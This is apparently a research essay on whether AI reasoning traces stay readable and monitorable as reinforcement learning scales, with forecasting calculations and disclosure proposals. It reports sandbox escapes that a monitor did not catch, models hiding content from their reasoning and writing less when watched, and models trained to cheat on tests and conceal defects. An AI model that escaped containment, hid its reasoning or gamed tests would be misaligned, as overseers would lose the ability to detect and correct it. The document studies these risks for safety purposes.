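The UK AI Security Institute has some of the best access of any outside group. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it with the company's cybersecurity filters turned off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) draws on pre-release testing of this kind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the report's main results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

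The first test asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best previously tested model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The second test asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning without being asked.

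In the third test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

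The three tests are valuable measures of monitorability, but none of them scores how readable a trace is. They also compare finished or nearly finished models rather than checkpoints from one run.

Secrecy limits even what the institute can publish. It identifies the newest model it tested only by the code name DERWENT and reports a figure of 32% for it on the sandbox test. Because the institute doesn't name the developer, readers can't tell which earlier models came from the same company, let alone estimate how much training DERWENT had.

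Test traces may also differ from the ones a model writes in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they were aware of a monitor. Such awareness could also affect how clearly a model writes.

Developers can also stop providing access. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The December results show that the institute still had pre-release access to at least one recent Anthropic model. But if a company withheld only the models with the worst traces, the remaining results would make its record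 look better than it was.

### What this does to the dose-response curve

For most frontier models, outsiders have neither the readability scores nor the training amounts, and they would need both to plot how readability changes with training.

The models that outsiders can measure are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies have more reason to hide traces that are embarrassing or baffling, and more reason to tidy traces during training if they intend to show them. Both incentives would make visible traces more readable than hidden ones. This weakens nostalgebraist's argument that o3 is an outlier, since much of its evidence comes from models with visible traces. It doesn't overturn the argument, because DeepSeek released R1-Zero despite its poor readability, and the excerpts from Claude's hidden traces are in clear English.

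### Reasons to hide traces and reasons to show them

A company that shows customers its model's raw traces also gives competitors material to train their own models. DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen models on R1's outputs and got capable reasoning models without repeating R1's reinforcement learning. Such copying may be part of what Anthropic means by misuse, though Anthropic doesn't specify this in its documentation.

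The safety argument for hiding traces is that publishing them would attract complaints, which would lead developers to train the traces to look harmless. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of 41 that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take this risk seriously in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They also describe an indirect route. If people who rate a model's answers can also see its traces, their preferences may end up in the grader, which then shapes the traces without access to them. But they note that users who can see traces can report problems, and they don't recommend either hiding or publishing traces.

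However, hiding traces from the public only weakly protects them from training pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed hidden traces to graders. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says trace monitoring is becoming less reliable partly because a model's private reasoning now blends with conversation that the company has to supervise.

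The strongest evidence for openness is nostalgebraist's correction of Jose's result, which was possible only because DeepSeek had released R1's weights. If R1 had been hidden, other researchers would still be citing the original score. Errors in a company's favour also go uncorrected in hidden models, because outsiders currently have no way to catch them.

Some disclosures may reach regulators but not researchers. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice such results are filed with the EU's AI Office. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended developing common standards and using monitorability as a key metric in deployment decisions in its January 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*.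 Neither the filings nor the standards would necessarily show how readability changes as training runs longer.

### A readability curve without the traces

The arguments for secrecy concern the text of the traces and hardly apply to a few average scores. A developer could give several checkpoints the same fixed questions, score the traces privately and publish the results. Korbak and colleagues suggest having a language model rate traces for clarity and coherence. They also suggest that developers consider going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training, which would require scoring checkpoints anyway.

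The developer wouldn't have to reveal how much training the model received. It could label each checkpoint with the fraction $f$ of the run completed. If the whole run used an undisclosed amount $T$, then

$$\log_2(fT) = \log_2 f + \log_2 T$$

so hiding $T$ shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Suppose the average scores on the 0-to-4 scale were 3.6 at an eighth of the run, 3.5 at a quarter, 3.4 at half and 3.3 at the end. Anyone could see that readability was falling by 0.1 with each doubling and hadn't levelled off. To connect one generation with the next, the developer could add a ratio, such as "2.5 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous model".

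A useful report would need a little more than the averages:

- The score of the model before reinforcement learning, and of the released model after safety training.
- The share of traces scoring 0 or 1, because a few long loops can disappear into an average.
- The average trace length at each checkpoint, and scores for the first 2,000 tokens alone.
- Whether the recipe included a language reward, a length penalty, fine-tuning on traces or any grader that could see them.
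- The judge's instructions and the name of a fixed open-weight judge model, so that outsiders can test it on traces they can read.

With 200 questions and four attempts at each question per checkpoint, the developer would have to score 4,800 traces across six checkpoints, a trivial amount of work compared with a training run. The questions should be public, with a similar private set used to check whether the developer had trained on the public ones.

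An outside evaluator could check the scores by choosing 300 traces at random from each checkpoint, reading them under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only the number that were unreadable. If 1% of a checkpoint's traces were unreadable, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the rate was below about 1%, and hand-picked excerpts cannot provide that evidence.

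Publishing scores would put some pressure on companies to improve them, and the easiest way to do that is to train the traces directly. Publishing traces carries the same risk, but the risk is weaker with scores because a poor score is unlikely to cause a scandal. Listing the graders that saw the traces would help readers spot such training. If a company's scores jumped in the same model generation that it began fine-tuning on selected traces, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause.

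## Forecasting readability under far larger training budgets

Even with published scores for every checkpoint, we still wouldn't know what happens in runs far longer than any so far. Suppose that in a hypothetical run, 0.5% of the tokens in the traces are unreadable at step 1,000 and 1% at step 10,000, and we want to know the share at a million steps.

If the share grows linearly with the logarithm of training steps, each tenfold increase in steps adds half a percentage point, and the share reaches 2%. If each tenfold increase doubles the share, it reaches 4%. If the share levels off at step 10,000, it stays at about 1%. All three curves fit both measurements exactly, and so would a curve that rises and later falls.

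None of these rules can hold over every range. The straight line reaches zero at step 100 and is negative at earlier steps. The doubling curve passes 100% before the seventh tenfold increase after step 10,000.

### Measurement error and the number of tenfold increases

Suppose researchers score 800 traces per checkpoint, and all the unreadable text is in a few traces, each half unreadable. A 1% share then means about 16 such traces. The standard error is roughly 0.18 percentage points at step 1,000 and 0.25 at step 10,000. The 95% interval for the rise between them runs from −0.1 to 1.1 points, so the researchers couldn't be sure that the share had risen.

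The forecasts become less certain the further they extend. At a million steps, the straight-line forecast ranges from about 0.4% to 3.6%, and the doubling forecast from about 0.5% to 30%. A plateau at 1% is well within both ranges.

The obvious test is to train for longer and compare the last checkpoint with the straight line through the first two. The table gives the last checkpoint's expected distance from that line, in standard errors, under each of the other two forecasts. If the distance is below about two standard errors, the test does not rule out the straight line.

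| Last checkpoint | Traces scored per checkpoint | Share keeps doubling | Share levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Step 100,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Step 1 million | 800 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Step 1 million | 8,000 | 6.6 | 3.7 |

A convincing test therefore needs to extend training from step 10,000 to about step 1,000,000 and sample several thousand traces per checkpoint. In practice it probably needs more, because attempts at the same question tend to fail together and results vary between random seeds.

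At R1-Zero's pace, a million training steps would occupy 512 chips for just over two years and cost about \$19 million. Including checkpoints from steps 10 and 100 would add tenfold increases in training length to the comparison at almost no extra cost, but some changes can be specific to the start of a run, such as the small Llama model's switch from Ukrainian to English between steps 100 and 250.

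### How fast reinforcement learning compute is growing

The best public estimate of growth in reinforcement learning compute comes from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which came out four months earlier, and Epoch AI interprets this as reinforcement learning compute. It expected growth of about tenfold every few months to continue until reinforcement learning caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. The tenfold rate is based only on the increase from o1 to o3.

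If training budgets grow fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. One year of growth would move the invented run from 1% to 1.3% on the straight line and to 1.5% on the doubling curve. A sample of 800 traces would be too small to distinguish these results from each other or from a plateau.

Epoch AI's starting point also needs correcting. It put the reinforcement learning for R1 at about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, based on the estimate of generated text that was 128 times too high. The corrected figure is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The largest training runs of any kind used more than $10^{26}$, so reaching their scale from R1 would take over four tenfold increases, whereas Epoch AI's figure implied just over two. If o1 was near R1 in scale, the fast phase could have lasted about twice as long as Epoch AI expected, though OpenAI may well have used much more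 compute than DeepSeek.

Recent disclosures put an upper limit on the training compute of most Anthropic frontier models, but they don't show how quickly reinforcement learning compute is growing. Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than $10^{26}$ operations, which includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their pretraining loss over time, but that measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that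 companies report how they allocate compute. A separate figure for reinforcement learning would give outsiders the data they lack for plotting readability against reinforcement learning compute.

Growth in training budgets may slow soon. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a gain which takes 100 times as much compute when the model answers questions takes 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that increases this large were affordable only because they began from a very low base, and that most future gains will need much longer traces. If so, trace length may matter more to readers than extra training.

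Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Efficiency gains would make compute a worse measure of training, because the same amount of compute would change a model more.

Developers also don't use all of a larger budget for more training steps. A developer with 100 times the compute might train a model five times as large on traces five times as long, which leaves enough for only four times as many traces. If drift depends on the number of traces, readability would change no more under the hundredfold budget than over the single year of growth described above.

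### The argument for decline

Because the curves are so uninformative, the case for decline rests heavily on incentives. Korbak and colleagues made this case in 2025. Before reasoning models, almost all the pressure on a model's text came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome rewards aren't tied to such data, so they might not favour readable text, especially if developers scale them up a great deal. A model could also, in principle, use its tokens with meanings that people can't decode. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which language models fine-tuned on outcome rewards moved away from readable English.

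OpenAI describes the same pressure as effectively a search for the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. If that is right, readable wording lasts as long as it is useful or nothing happens to displace it.

This is an argument that readability is not guaranteed, and it includes no estimate of how fast readability might decline. Korbak and colleagues themselves say that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use their traces much as people use language, and that people can understand current traces by default.

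**Ordinary language may already be the best medium for a model**, because it learns to reason from human text. Shorthand that works less well would earn less reward and cost the developer money. The Qwen experiment that rewarded unreadable traces supports this objection, because the model produced plenty of gibberish but no useful notation.

Even if human-readable text isn't the most efficient medium for thought, as *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* has an imagined capabilities researcher argue, that is mainly a reason to expect developers to drop text altogether. It doesn't show that a model that still has to write will find something better than English.

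A better reply to the efficiency objection is that wording can drift without becoming more efficient. If "watchers" and "graders" serve a model equally well, the reward doesn't favor either word. Suppose each update randomly raises or lowers the odds of choosing "watchers", with equal probability. The typical change in the logarithm of the odds then grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the odds typically change by a factor of 1.65 over 10,000 steps, they typically change by a factor of about 150 over a million. This assumes nothing pulls the wording back, such as a KL penalty or further training on human text, and it doesn't predict whether the words that spread will be confusing. Training runs with shuffled rewards would measure this drift directly.

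Developers usually fine-tune a new model on selected readable traces before reinforcement learning, which could reset the drift away from readability. If it does, readability would depend more on the amount of training since the last reset than on the total across generations.

How well this works depends on what the developer's filter can recognize. Suppose each run adds one percentage point of unreadable text, and the filter removes 80% of all unreadable text before the next generation learns from it. The unreadable share at the end of each run then settles at 1.25%, or at 5% if the filter removes only 20%. Both figures assume that runs stop getting longer. A filter should catch stray Chinese characters easily, but it could miss a word like "aggregator" every time, because the word looks normal even though its meaning has changed. The experiments on language mixing give another reason for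 caution, since several models fine-tuned to reason in one language abandoned it once reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers.

**Developers prefer readable text** because they need it for debugging and monitoring, and they can reject a checkpoint that they can't read. This is probably the strongest of the objections for released models, because it holds even if drift is strong, as long as someone notices the drift and acts. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, however, calls today's mostly understandable reasoning a "happy accident" that changes in post-training could end.

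Developers also want traces that look harmless and are short, since short traces cost less to generate. Training for either can remove information while leaving the sentences clean, as it did in Google's small run. A preference for readable text may therefore produce high readability scores while making it harder to see what the model is doing.

The o3 checkpoints are the best evidence that drift happens at frontier scale when a developer doesn't prevent it, although whether o3 is typical is still disputed. Sullivan and Koller's theorem about drift and reward adds little here, because their definition of drift includes changes that leave every sentence clear. A slow rise in unusual wording seems plausible in long runs that reward only outcomes. The argument is much weaker for released models, because developers can intervene at several points between reinforcement learning and release.

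### Training for informative traces

Developers might also be able to repair traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model writes $n$ traces for the same prompt, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$, and let $L_i$ be the length of output $i$ in tokens. The reward for trace $i$ is

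$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

so a trace scores well if it makes its own output much more probable than the group's traces do on average. Suppose there are four traces and the output is the single letter B. If the model gives B a probability of 0.9 after the trace that led to it and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If B is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is zero, because reading the trace doesn't help anyone predict the answer.

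The training caps the reward for the most informative traces so that it concentrates on the less informative ones. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, because the model could otherwise raise its reward by developing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models whose traces they had made worse on purpose:

- They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The score combines legibility with coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning behind the answer. The repair recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics it recovered 23.6%.
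- They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on programming tests and keep quiet about it. A monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% after it. The cheating itself fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%.
- They taught another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, through invented documents, to conceal product defects from customers. After the repair, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor's success at catching the remaining ones rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

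The improvements are large in the last two cases. The first case is closest to ordinary training, but its improvement is the least impressive because rewarding longer traces worked about as well. In the programming test, by contrast, a control that produced traces of similar length raised detection only to 3.9%.

The method targets missing information, and Anwar and colleagues say that legibility still needs separate work. This is because the model itself is the reader in the formula, so a garbled trace that the model can use gets the same reward as a clear one. The penalty against private codes wouldn't help with drift that has already happened, since it keeps meanings close to those the model had when the repair began. If "aggregator" already meant "grader" by then, the penalty would tend to preserve that meaning. Applying the method before reinforcement learning has changed the vocabulary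 might avoid this, but nobody has shown that the gains survive further training.

A direct reward for readability would have a different weakness. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their legibility and coverage scores because a model may learn to raise its scores without making its traces easier to follow. Anwar and colleagues used those scores only to check the result.

Adding such a repair at the end of training would make the released model's traces more readable but wouldn't change the readability curve during reinforcement learning. Repeated repairs between stretches of reinforcement learning would produce a sawtooth curve, and anyone who scored only the checkpoints after each repair would see a plateau.

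### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The readability of traces matters less if models do most of their reasoning outside them. Today's traces carry real reasoning partly because of a limit in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, and later layers can send results back to earlier ones only by writing a token. Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace.

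New architectures can relax this limit. Some reason in the network's internal numbers without writing anything down. A looped transformer runs its internal state through the same layers several times before writing each token. draganover relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra works this way. As a rough illustration, a model that can do 100 dependent steps per token needs at least ten tokens for a 1,000-step problem. With four loops, it can do 400 steps per token and needs only three tokens.

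Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind to turn this idea into a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without text. Redwood has separately proposed that companies disclose how much of this reasoning their architectures allow. The measure describes what an architecture permits, so a model with a high score might still write out most of its reasoning.

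Traces could become more readable while overseers can read less of the model's reasoning. Suppose one model writes out 80% of its reasoning steps, of which 1% are unreadable, and a later model writes out 20%, of which 0.5% are unreadable. The later model's trace is more readable, but the share of all reasoning steps that a reader can follow has fallen from about 79% to about 20%.

OpenAI's lifecycle study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, even without a new architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, written in September 2026, goes further and forecasts that within a year trace monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purpose developers now use it for. That forecast could come true even if traces remain as readable as they are now.

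### Observations that would favour each forecast

A year of growth in frontier training budgets is too little to distinguish between the forecasts, and outsiders would see only the released models. Open runs will probably provide more useful evidence by the end of 2027. Olmo 3.1 is the obvious place to start because its checkpoints already exist.

| Forecast | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
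| Steady decline | Each doubling of training adds about the same amount of unreadable text, in several seeds |
| Accelerating decline | Each doubling adds more than the one before, while trace length and task mix stay fixed |
| Plateau | Readability stays level over at least three doublings while accuracy keeps rising |
| Recovery | Readability falls and then rises under an unchanged recipe, with no repair stage or fine-tuning in between |
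| The question becomes moot | Models solve longer problems without a trace, and companies adopt designs that allow more reasoning between tokens |

The accuracy condition matters for the plateau because a model that has stopped learning may also stop drifting. Timing matters for recovery because an improvement in the first few hundred steps could just be training removing flaws the model started with. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines gains in the early stages of RLVR, and gibberish in Meta's Code World Model also became rarer at first.

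Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition could help explain a decline if one appears. If training consistently favours traces with odd words, similar wording should spread across several seeds, and removing the reward responsible should slow that spread. If there is no consistent pressure and each seed drifts towards different words, chance is the better explanation, and stronger pressure towards ordinary language might stop the drift with little loss of accuracy.

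Tidy traces from a new closed model, or one bizarre excerpt from another, should change these forecasts very little. Readability scores from several checkpoints of a longer run, with no training pressure on the traces, would be far more informative.
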